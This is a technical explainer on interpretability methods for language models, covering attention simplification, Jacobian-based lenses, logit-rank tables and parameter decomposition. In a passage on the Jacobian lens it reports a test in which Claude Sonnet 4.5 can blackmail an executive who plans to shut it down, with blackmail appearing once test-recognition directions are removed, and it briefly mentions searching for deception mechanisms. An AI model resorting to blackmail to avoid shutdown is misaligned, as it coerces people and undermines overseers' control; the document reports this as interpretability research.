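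Friedman and colleagues used the SVD of keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences to reduce the dimension of a network's keys and queries, then tested the reduced network on brackets whose partners were at least ten positions back. With four dimensions, it made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar structures, meaning patterns of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training with other bracket types. On new structures, the original remained almost perfect, but the reduced network often gave different answers. This gap also appeared on short sequences, so sequence length doesn't explain it. Replacing each key and query with the centre of a cluster of similar ones produced the same gap.

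The four dimensions give a plausible but incomplete explanation. Plots of them show the nesting depth, the position in the sequence, and whether the depth is odd or even, which fits a known hand-written algorithm that matches brackets by depth. But the reduced network often attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. It kept track of whether the depth was odd or even but lost some of the finer information about depth. On sequences nested more deeply than in training, the original network was right about 75 per cent of the time. A reduced network with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases that the original got right. Its mistakes resembled the original's at shallow depths but not at depths beyond ten.

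A stand-in can also be more accurate than the original network. Friedman and colleagues replaced the attention percentages with a rule that puts all attention on the highest-scoring token. The simplified network matched the original except on deeply nested brackets, where it was slightly more accurate. In those cases, the original often gave the right bracket the most attention but spread some over others, which the simplified rule prevented. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have expected the original to handle deep nesting better than it does.

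The SVD test was repeated on four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code, simplifying one attention head (a unit of an attention layer) at a time. The transformers were trained on Java functions with up to three levels of brackets. Agreement with the original was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but it did not fall on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because nearby text in real code is often enough to predict the right bracket. The drop was largest for tasks that need precise lookup, such as closing brackets and repeating earlier names. With 16 of its 64 dimensions left, one head agreed with the original on 75 per cent of repeated words in Java and as few as 61 per cent in another language. This head appears to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed. In a further test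 on translating commands into actions, agreement fell slightly for longer sequences but not for a new verb.

Fitting the SVD to more varied inputs might reduce these gaps, but Friedman and colleagues point out that rare features may still vary too little to be kept. Their networks were small, but *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found a similar limit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. For ordinary multiple-choice questions, the researchers could greatly compress the queries, keys and values of a head that picks the answer's letter without losing performance. The compressed directions partly represented an answer's position in the list. When random labels replaced the usual letters, position in the list explained only part of the head's behaviour.

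One can also choose directions by their effect on attention instead of by their variance. *AttSVD* (2026) weights the keys by the covariance of the queries before computing the SVD, so that variation in the keys with no effect on the attention scores doesn't influence the result. According to the paper, the resulting directions still mix position with content. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for low-rank parts of the queries and keys that match a nameable feature, such as a semantic category, and finds some in large language models.

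### A checking procedure

These results suggest the following checks, whichever stand-in one uses:

1. State the claim before testing it, including the inputs it covers. "This head matches brackets by depth, at any depth" is a claim that can fail. "Four dimensions capture the head" is too vague to test.
2. Measure agreement with the network on familiar inputs and on inputs that differ in ways the claim covers, such as longer texts, deeper nesting or another programming language. Fit the stand-in without using any of these test inputs.
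3. Compare errors case by case. If a network is right on 95 of 100 cases and a stand-in is right on all 100, they agree on 95 per cent, but the stand-in reproduces none of the network's mistakes.
4. Intervene on the network. Use the stand-in to predict how the output will change when one removes a direction or swaps in its value from another input, then make the change and compare its size and direction with the prediction.
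5. Repeat the test with a random projection of equal size. This is a low bar for a projection from 32 dimensions to four, because a random one keeps only an eighth of the squared length on average. For a stricter control, change the activations in random directions by as much as the SVD did. If this does less harm, the dropped directions mattered more than their variance suggested.

A failed search needs the same checks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a case in which researchers search a stand-in for a deception mechanism and find none. They can conclude only that they found no such mechanism in the stand-in. The original network could still have one, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different methods. One way to make the result more informative is to train a network with a known deceptive mechanism, fit the same kind of stand-in to it,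 and see whether the search finds the mechanism.

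## Summarising a language model with linear maps

No linear model can match a large language model on every input, so a linear summary can capture only part of what the model does. It can reproduce the model's computation for one input, describe typical effects averaged over many inputs, or ignore the internals and describe structure in a table of outputs. Researchers have tried all three on current models. The first two use the model's Jacobian, the matrix that gives how much each output changes for a small change in each input.

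### One input: freezing the gates

Suppose a unit outputs x₁x₂, where x₂ acts as a gate that controls how much of x₁ gets through. At the input (3, 2), the output is 6. Freezing the gate at 2 turns the unit into the linear map 2x₁ + 0x₂, which also gives 6. The ordinary Jacobian at this point is (2, 3), and multiplying it by the input gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, twice the true output.

The ordinary Jacobian predicts changes better than the frozen map. If x₂ rises from 2 to 2.1, the output rises from 6 to 6.3. The Jacobian correctly predicts a rise of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, while the frozen map predicts no change.

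*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) applies this kind of freezing to whole transformers. It freezes the attention percentages, the input-dependent gates in the feed-forward layers, and the divisors in the normalisation layers, which divide each vector by a measure of its overall size.

The remaining steps multiply by fixed matrices, and many open models add no constants. If x₁ to xₖ are now the vectors for the k tokens of a text, the final vector, from which the model computes its logits, is

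y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

with one matrix per token. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian, because the software detaches the frozen values from its calculation of slopes.

In double-precision arithmetic, this sum differs from the model's own result by less than one part in ten trillion. The ordinary Jacobian's result is far from the model's. Golden demonstrates the method on Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and on several others, including Phi 4 and OLMo 2. The method requires no training, and computing the matrices for eight tokens takes 10 to 20 seconds. Each vector in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 numbers, so the matrices for eight tokens have about 75 million entries in total.

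Exactness at one input is a limited property because many different weights give the same output, as with mesomorphic networks. In the example, freezing x₁ instead of x₂ gives the map 0x₁ + 3x₂, which also outputs 6 but credits all of it to x₂. Because Golden freezes the attention percentages, the matrices credit a word for the information that attention copies from it but not for changing where the model attends.

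### What the singular vectors contain

To interpret each matrix, Golden computes its SVD and looks for the tokens closest to the singular vectors. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The singular vectors on the output side correspond to plausible next words, such as "most" and "first". Those on the input side correspond to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to other words with no clear connection to it.

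The same method works on the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, which continues the sentence with "only", the early layers give unintelligible tokens. From layer 25 onwards, the leading vectors include "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and "only" becomes prominent later. In the last layer that Golden lists, some vectors contain parts of a bridge ("span", "deck") and words for coasts. Others contain place names such as "Kuwait" and "Edmonton", for which a reader can easily invent a reason.

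The matrices have very low effective rank. Golden measures it by the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Across 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1.01 means the largest squared singular value makes up 99 per cent of the sum. The matrices for later tokens had higher stable ranks.

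It is less clear what this low rank means for the model. The map is valid at only one input, where each matrix turns a single vector into another, whatever its rank. A factor with a large singular value contributes nothing if its input direction is perpendicular to the token's vector. The rank describes how the matrix would act on other vectors, for which the model would use different matrices.

Golden does offer some evidence that the matrices contain information that is useful more widely. They applied the matrices that an intermediate layer of Qwen 3 8B produces for "The Golden Gate" to the vectors of "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into that layer's activations. The model continued with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Llama 3.1 8B, given a prompt about visiting Arizona, wrote about hiking the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. Golden calls these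 pilot results. There is one example for each of three models, and no comparison with simpler ways of steering a model towards a topic.

### Why the map fails nearby

A network whose only nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero is exactly linear within each region of its input space, so one map usually covers nearby inputs too. In a current language model, the gates, percentages and divisors vary continuously, so almost any change to the input changes them all a little, and these changes build up through dozens of layers. According to Golden, the matrices become extremely different even a short distance from the original input.

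Golden thinks this matters less for language than for images, because a language model only receives the vectors of actual tokens, never a vector slightly different from that of "bridge". But to see how the prediction depends on "bridge", a reader has to compare it with another word, which is a much larger change than a small step and requires a new set of matrices. Golden proposes computing the matrices for many predictions and looking for patterns among them, using a faster algorithm that finds only the leading singular vectors.

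### An average over a thousand prompts

Averaging gives up exactness in return for one map that applies everywhere. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, call their version the Jacobian lens. For each layer l, they compute

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)

where hₗ(t) is the residual stream at layer l and position t, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream at the last layer and the same or a later position. The average runs over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble the text used in training. These are ordinary Jacobians, without frozen gates, so they measure the effects of small changes.

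To read an activation h, the analyst computes

softmax(U norm(Jₗh))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, U is the matrix that produces the logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later. Each token also has a direction at each layer, which is its row of UJₗ. Apart from the normalisation, the token's score is the dot product of this direction with the activation.

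An older method, the logit lens, omits Jₗ and applies U directly to the intermediate activation. The two methods agree closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens gives meaningful words earlier in the network. Another method, the tuned lens, fits a linear map from each layer to the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that this tends to give the model's final answer instead of the intermediate step. If an activation for "spider" usually leads the model to compute "eight", the fitted map learns to output "eight", whereas the Jacobian measures the effect of a small push towards "spider" by itself.

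In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The number 21 tops the lens's list first, followed by 42 some layers later and 49 only in the final layers.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that the average of the slopes across contexts equals the slope of the average score, so a token's direction is the one in which a small step raises the token's score fastest on average. But effects with opposite signs cancel. In the gate x₁x₂, the slope for x₁ is x₂. If x₂ is 1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half, the average slope is zero and the lens would miss x₁, even though x₁ affects the output in every context.

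Theoretical work has begun to describe what remains after the averaging. Ostrow (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, shows that the lens favours "coherent" features, roughly the directions in which small disturbances grow strongly and consistently as they pass to the output. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the lens as an estimate of the model's expected future outputs. They analyse its bias, trace its readings to a few concepts the model is likely to express soon, and propose a correction that recovers intermediate concepts more often.

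### Swapping one concept for another

A list of words may look sensible without being related to how the model reaches its answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping concepts. They measured how much of an activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts, left the rest of the activation unchanged and let the model continue. The model's answer then changed from 8 to 6.

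They tested 50 such two-step questions, each time replacing the unspoken intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The answer that fits the new concept became the model's top choice in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Any direction associated with spiders might work, so these results don't show that the lens directions are special. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a vector for each concept by averaging activations, without using the lens. They split each vector into a part that 16 or 25 lens directions can reproduce and a remainder, then repeated the swap with each part on two tasks. In one, the model chooses something in a category, such as a sport, and then names it. The other uses 90 two-step questions.

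| What they swapped | Naming task: new item among the top five answers | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Lens part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The lens part makes up only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance in the naming task and 10 to 15 per cent in the two-step questions, but it produces most of the effect. As with the simplified attention layers, an approximation that kept only the highest-variance directions could easily have discarded it.

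The lens directions do not control everything the model does with a concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight prose passages, one of them in Spanish, and swapped the direction for each passage's language with another language's. For the Spanish passage, the model identified the language as "French" and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in all of these tasks, so a word's appearance in the list does not establish that the model is using it for the task.

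From these and other experiments, Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens reveals something like a global workspace. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once, and we can report and reason with that selection. They don't claim that language models share the brain's whole architecture, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

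### What the lens misses

The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the average slope is a poor approximation across so many later layers.

The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to connect. Other concepts may have no suitable token. This limit may explain some failed swaps. In a test of 16 kinds of question, such as the capital or the language of a country, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose directions had been only weakly active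 before the swap.

Even a good list does not show how its words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to one thought or to several. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that they cannot make sense of some lists, and they have not measured how often this happens.

Anthropic asked an outside researcher for a public assessment, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The reviewer accepts that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives useful access to it, but takes no strong view on the comparison with the brain. The reviewer is more cautious about practical use, and expects the lens to miss important concepts and produce many false positives. The reviewer would use it to generate hypotheses about why a model did something, and would want other evidence to confirm them.

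The reviewer disagrees with Gurnee and colleagues about a test in which Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 out of 180. They conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour. The reviewer finds this evidence less reliable than the swaps, because removing the directions also discourages the model from writing those words, and what it writes early in a response influences what comes later. This objection is weaker for the two-step questions, which the model answers immediately.

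The reviewer and two colleagues also tried to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. The lens worked on multilingual questions and misspelled words, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of errors in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This suggests that the directions for concepts such as "France" and "Paris" overlap, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. Gurnee and colleagues had considered this explanation for Sonnet 4.5, but found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer. That would be surprising if swapping the concept worked only by partly swapping the answer. The reviewer accepts this argument for Claude and suspects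 that the facts in the Qwen test were too easy.

A reader's comment under the review describes a test, with rules set in advance, of whether a lens for Qwen 2.5 7B could detect that a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.75 and a method that only counts words in the transcript scored 0.69, a lead too small to pass the test. In this test, the lens did not produce the false positives that the reviewer expects, where it would find hidden behaviour that was not there.

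The lens takes little enough computation that others can settle such questions. A lens made from ten prompts is nearly as good as one made from 1,000, and the reviewer's team computed a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight graphics cards.

### A table of logits for every continuation

Researchers can also look for linear structure using only a model's outputs. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) defines a table with one row for every possible beginning of a text, called a history. Each column combines a possible continuation, called a future, with a possible next token. The entry for history h, future f and token z is the logit of z after the model has read h followed by f, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. For example, h could be "My sister moved to Paris.", f could be "She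 speaks fluent" and z could be "French".

If this table has rank d, there are d histories whose rows can be combined in a weighted sum to give the row of any other history. The same weights apply to every future. Golowich and colleagues call d the model's logit rank.

A language model's architecture does not guarantee low rank. For any single future, the model computes the logits by multiplying a final vector of a few thousand numbers by a fixed matrix, which limits the rank of that future's columns to a few thousand. But each future could depend on different properties of the history, and then the rank of the whole table could be as high as its number of rows.

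The full table is too large to compute, so Golowich and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. They kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future, which gives about 5 billion entries. They did this for two sizes of OLMo, an open model, and for small versions of Llama, Gemma and Mamba. Mamba is not a transformer, so any structure it shares with the others can't come from the transformer design. Most of their main tests used Wikipedia text, and others used scientific papers, code, mathematics and web pages.

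### How fast the error falls

Golowich and colleagues found that the singular values roughly follow a power law,

sᵢ ≈ C / i^α

For the larger OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, α was 0.536, and for most of the other tables it was also slightly above 0.5. The value 0.5 is a threshold because at α = 0.5 the squared singular values fall as 1/i, and their sum grows without limit as the table grows. The number of factors needed to account for a fixed share of the table stays bounded when α is above 0.5, even for an infinitely large table, but keeps growing with the table when α is below 0.5.

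The exponent is only slightly above the threshold, which limits how much a few factors can explain. If the law held exactly with α = 0.536, the first 500 factors would account for 76 per cent of the sum of squares in a table of 10,000 rows but only 39 per cent in an infinite one. (These shares exclude the largest factor, as the fit does.) With an exponent of 0.49, the share for the infinite table would be zero. Golowich and colleagues expect the law to hold for larger tables because the exponent hardly changed when they made the table up to 16 times smaller, but they can't check it for all possible texts.

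They also turned each set of logits in the approximate table back into probabilities and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own probabilities. This measures how much worse the approximation predicts the model's choices than the model's own probabilities do. The divergence also fell as a power of the rank, for ranks from 5 to 500, and followed nearly the same line for tables of different sizes.

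Training creates this structure; before it, the smaller OLMo model had an exponent of 0.374, well below the threshold. Early in training, the error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply, then rose slowly towards its final value. The model was therefore easiest to compress before training ended, and nobody has yet explained why.

The relationships between histories also persist when the futures are nonsense. Golowich and colleagues scrambled the tokens of all the futures and found that the leading factors of the new table still overlapped strongly with those of the original. Factors from different language models overlapped as well. They also combined a model's predictions after some texts to approximate its predictions after another. This produced coherent text that matched the model more closely than an earlier checkpoint from its training did, which confirms that the linear relationships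 hold over many tokens, not just the next one.

### Low logit rank and switched affine networks

Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model can be written as a switched affine network with a state of d numbers if and only if its logit tables have rank at most d. Such a network updates its state at each token by multiplying it by that token's matrix. In their version, the matrix can also depend on the position in the text.

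One direction of the proof starts with the network's state after history h, which is a list of d numbers. Reading the future f multiplies this list by a series of matrices that depend only on f, and a final matrix gives the logits. Every entry of the table is therefore the dot product of d numbers determined by the history and d numbers determined by the future and token, so the table's rank is at most d. The table for the film-review network that keeps a score and a flag has rank at most three, because the network's added constants require a third number that is always 1.

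To prove the converse, we choose d histories such that every history's row is a weighted sum of their rows, and we use the current history's weights as the state. When we add a token to the current history, its new row is the sum, with the same weights, of the rows for the d histories with that token added. Each of those rows is also a weighted sum of the original d rows, so the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the token.

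The theorem requires exact low rank, but real models are only approximately low rank. Small errors in the table might accumulate as the network updates its state, so approximate low rank does not by itself guarantee a good switched affine network.

In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (December 2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty studied whether an algorithm can efficiently learn a language model with low logit rank. An algorithm probably can't do this from sample texts alone, because even models of rank 2 can encode noisy parity, the problem of finding which of many bits determine an answer that is sometimes wrong. Cryptographers assume that no fast method exists for this problem. The task becomes feasible if the algorithm can request the model's logits after any text it chooses. Golowich and colleagues give an algorithm for this setting that also works when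 the rank is only approximately low. Its running time and number of requests grow polynomially with the rank, vocabulary size and text length.

The guarantee assumes that the approximation improves much faster with rank than it does in practice. The algorithm needs an average error of at most 1/d^c at rank d, for a sufficiently large constant c. Golowich and colleagues measured a c of about 0.1 on a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo. At that rate, halving the error requires about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem therefore doesn't yet cover the models that motivated it, although it deals with the right kind of error.

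A simplified version of the algorithm produced a model of rank 4,000 from a small network trained on children's stories. The low-rank model wrote mostly grammatical sentences with odd phrasing, such as one about a bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". It would need a matrix of 16 million entries for each token if written out in full as a switched affine network, while the original network has 8 million parameters in total.

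### What each summary lets a reader predict

The detached Jacobian can divide a model's output exactly among the words of the prompt, but it can't predict the output for a different prompt. For example, the matrices for "The bridge out of Marin is the" can't show how the continuation would change if "tunnel" replaced "bridge". Getting the matrices for the new prompt requires running the model on it, which already produces the new continuation.

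The Jacobian lens makes a testable prediction. If "bridge" is high on the list at a middle layer, replacing its direction with the one for "tunnel" should move the output towards the model's answer for a tunnel. The experiments on two-step questions suggest that this often works when the model has to reason with the concept, but the Spanish passage suggests it may not when the model is only continuing a text. One can't yet tell in advance which case applies, so an explanation based on the lens has to include the result of the swap.

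A low-rank table of logits predicts more than the other summaries but is the hardest to interpret. Once an analyst has estimated a new prompt's weights from its logits after a few futures, the table gives approximate logits after all the other futures it contains. But the weights have no known meaning, and the factors are as arbitrary as those of the students' test scores. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether concepts can be extracted from this representation. An obvious first step would be to apply varimax to the histories' weights and check whether histories with large weights on the same factor share a topic or style.

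Low rank therefore does not explain why any of these summaries is readable. The Jacobian lens is the easiest to read, but it is not low-rank: it has more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, and in the middle layers they span most of that space. A reader can use it because each direction is labelled with a word and only about 25 directions are noticeably active at a time. Golden's matrices are close to rank one, but they become readable only when someone looks up the nearest tokens, some of which have no apparent connection to the text.

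## Splitting a network's weights into rank-one parts

The Jacobian lens and the table of logits do not show which of a model's weights produce an answer. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which stay the same for every text. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input x, the first part adds (v₁·x)u₁ to the output. Researchers say it reads the direction v₁ and writes the direction u₁. If v₁·x is zero, deleting the part doesn't change the output for that input. The aim is to find parts of which only a few matter for any one input, so that a person can explain a prediction by going through those few.

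### Why the SVD doesn't find such parts

The SVD also gives a sum of this form, but its reading directions must be perpendicular to each other, and so must its writing directions. Suppose a matrix is the sum of part A, which reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, 0), and part B, which reads along (1, 1)/√2 and writes along (0, 1). The matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). Its SVD has the reading directions (0.92, 0.38) and (−0.38, 0.92), and neither matches the reading direction of A or B. The table shows what each part and each SVD factor adds to the output for two inputs.

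| Input | Output | Part A | Part B | SVD factor 1 | SVD factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.71) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.71) | (0.35, 0.35) | (−0.35, 0.35) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |

Computing the output for each input takes only one of the original parts, but it takes both SVD factors, whose contributions partly cancel. The eigenvectors of a bilinear layer can mix parts in the same way because they are also perpendicular.

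We cannot tell from the matrix alone that A and B are the right parts, because it can be split in infinitely many other ways. If all inputs were multiples of (0.92, 0.38) or (−0.38, 0.92), the SVD factors would be the right parts instead, because only one of them would matter for each input. A method for finding useful parts therefore needs typical inputs as well as the weights.

### More concepts than dimensions

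The SVD also gives at most as many factors as the matrix's rank, but a network may need more if it uses superposition, which means representing more concepts than a layer has dimensions. In a standard toy model, a network has to compress five numbers, most of them usually zero, into two dimensions and then recover them. It multiplies the five numbers by a 2-by-5 matrix W and then by Wᵀ, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero.

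Superposition works only if concepts rarely occur together. Suppose the columns of W have length one and point 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon, and the constant is −0.31. If only the first number is 1, the products are 1 for that number, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Adding the constant leaves only the first above zero. But if the first and third numbers are both 1, each becomes 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, while the second, which should be zero, becomes 0.31.

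When a single concept is present, the network uses only one column of W, so the natural parts are the five columns, even though W has rank two. The SVD gives only two factors, and the choice of those two is arbitrary because their singular values are equal.

### Three versions of the method

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components. Each component has as many parameters as the whole network, and the components must sum to the network's weights. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the k components with the highest estimates and trains their sum to reproduce the network's output. A penalty discourages components that have high rank or span many layers.

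Storing a thousand components this way takes a thousand times the memory of the network. The analyst also has to guess k in advance, and gradients can be poor estimates of the effect of removing a component. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems. Its method uses rank-one parts of single matrices, so a part of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. To test whether a part matters, the method removes random amounts of it and checks the output.

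On the toy model with five concepts, the method could use up to 20 parts. It used five, which pointed in the same directions as the columns and had 99 per cent of their length. The attribution-based method had shrunk its components to about 90 per cent. A second test added a 2-by-2 identity matrix, which passes both dimensions on unchanged, to the middle of the network. The method split this matrix into two parts, not one for each concept. This is correct because the network uses the whole matrix for every input.

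*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method, local loss landscape decomposition, which looks for directions in weight space that reconstruct the gradients for individual inputs rather than the weights.

Random removal proved too weak a test for language models. With thousands of parts, random amounts tend to average out, so they seldom include the most harmful combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that an optimiser could choose removals that made the output worse than random removals did. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, includes such an optimiser in training.

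### Four requirements

A helper network takes the model's activations as input and outputs an importance g between 0 and 1 for each part at each token. Training adjusts the parts and the helper network together, using five loss terms.

| Requirement | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| The parts add up to the weights | A penalty on the squared difference between each matrix and the sum of its parts |
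| Few parts matter for any one input | A penalty on the sum of gᵖ over all parts, with p falling from 2 to 0.4 during training |
| One can remove the rest in any combination | Two penalties on changes in the model's output, one under random removal and one under the most harmful removal the optimiser finds |
| Each part is simple | The restriction to rank one, and an extra penalty on parts that matter often |

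For the removals, the method multiplies each part by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r lies between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always stays in full. A part with importance 0 can stay, go or shrink by any amount, and the output should not change. In the random version r is a random number, and in the adversarial version the optimiser adjusts r to do as much damage as possible. Whatever the parts fail to reproduce goes into a leftover matrix, which always has importance 0.

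Bushnaq and colleagues explain that they need the strict condition "in any combination" to rule out decompositions that act as lookup tables. Such a decomposition could have a separate part for every training text, built to give exactly the model's output for that text and counted as important only there. With all the other parts switched off, it would score perfectly but reveal nothing about the model. If the other parts can be partly on, they disturb the output, and the decomposition fails the condition.

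The extra penalty discourages parts that do two unrelated jobs, for example one when v·x is positive and another when it is negative. For a part with importance 1 on n tokens of a batch, the penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). This expression is about 9,970 for one part that matters on 1,000 tokens, but totals about 8,970 for two parts that matter on 500 tokens each, so splitting the part reduces the penalty.

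The optimiser also needs limits. Suppose 1,000 unimportant parts each push an output up or down by 0.01 at random. Together they usually shift it by about 0.3, but an optimiser that removes all the downward pushes would shift it by about 5. To prevent this, the tests apply the same removals to a whole batch of texts, so the optimiser has to find faults that recur across the batch.

### A language model in ten thousand parts

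Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a large collection of English text and code. They split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices but not the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. Of the 38,912 parts they allowed, 9,972 were ever noticeably important. On average, 205 of these mattered for a given token, or between eight and nine per matrix.

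These matrices can have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so the model used fewer parts than an SVD might give. The decomposition allowed more parts than the rank because of superposition. But in the second layer's attention, for example, the four matrices used only 15, 48, 226 and 97 parts, and each can have a rank of up to 768.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text with only some of its weights. The last column gives the share of its original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

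| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

When the model runs with only the important parts, the typical probability it assigns to the correct next token falls from 6.7 to 5.3 per cent. This loss is larger than it looks, because most of a language model's training goes into gains of this size.

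The results under adversarial removal are much worse. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can still badly damage the model. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not desirable, because of the random pushes described above, but they expect a better method could get much closer to it. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

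### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the main alternative to parameter decomposition for feed-forward layers. A transcoder is a wide network trained to imitate a layer while using only a few of its own hidden units at a time. It replaces the layer with a new model, whereas parameter decomposition splits the original weights into parts. Some transcoders imitate a single layer, and others contribute to the outputs of several.

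Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers at once and compared the loss for a given number of active units or parts. Parameter decomposition did better than both kinds of transcoder under three ways of counting them. But they had trained the parts to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to imitate each layer. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, parameter decomposition no longer led consistently. The transcoders then did well mainly under the conditions they had been trained for, while the parts held up better under others.

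To compare readability, they gave a language model the intruder test with texts instead of words. The model had to pick out the text in which the part did not matter. The parts scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, as long as they ignored importances below 0.1.

The weight decomposition differed most clearly from transcoders as the limit on the number of parts rose eightfold. The decomposition kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 parts, while transcoders tend to use nearly all the units they have, dividing broad concepts into narrower ones. An analyst using transcoders has to decide how finely to divide the model, but in the decomposition the number of parts seems to depend on the model and the penalties.

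Unlike transcoders, the rank-one parts also cover attention. Researchers usually study the heads of an attention layer one at a time, but the decomposition found a pair of parts in the second layer that made several heads attend to the preceding tokens. Removing the pair's contribution reduced this attention in all of those heads.

### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. To explain this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues fitted new importances that only had to preserve it, which left 150 parts. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each part influenced later ones, and traced the two strongest routes back from the output.

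One route starts at "princess", where parts in the first feed-forward layer respond to female names and words about women. The last attention layer copies their signal to the position of "lost". Removing one part of that attention layer makes "his" the model's top prediction. The other route starts at "lost", where parts that respond to verbs make pronouns more likely as the next word.

Dropping the random and adversarial removals from the fitting left only six parts, which formed almost exactly the same two routes. With just these six, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.90, higher than the original model does. But the six cannot counteract the parts that favour other words, so adversarial removal of parts outside the six lowers the probability to less than 0.0005, compared with 0.44 for the account with 150 parts.

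A short explanation of a model's behaviour can be misleading, as a test on closing brackets shows. Removing certain attention parts from the full model lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.55 to 0.015. With all the parts outside the explanation switched off, the same removal left the probability at almost 1, so those attention parts would have seemed irrelevant. Many studies find circuits, the sets of parts responsible for a behaviour, by switching off everything else, and their circuits may be incomplete for the same reason.

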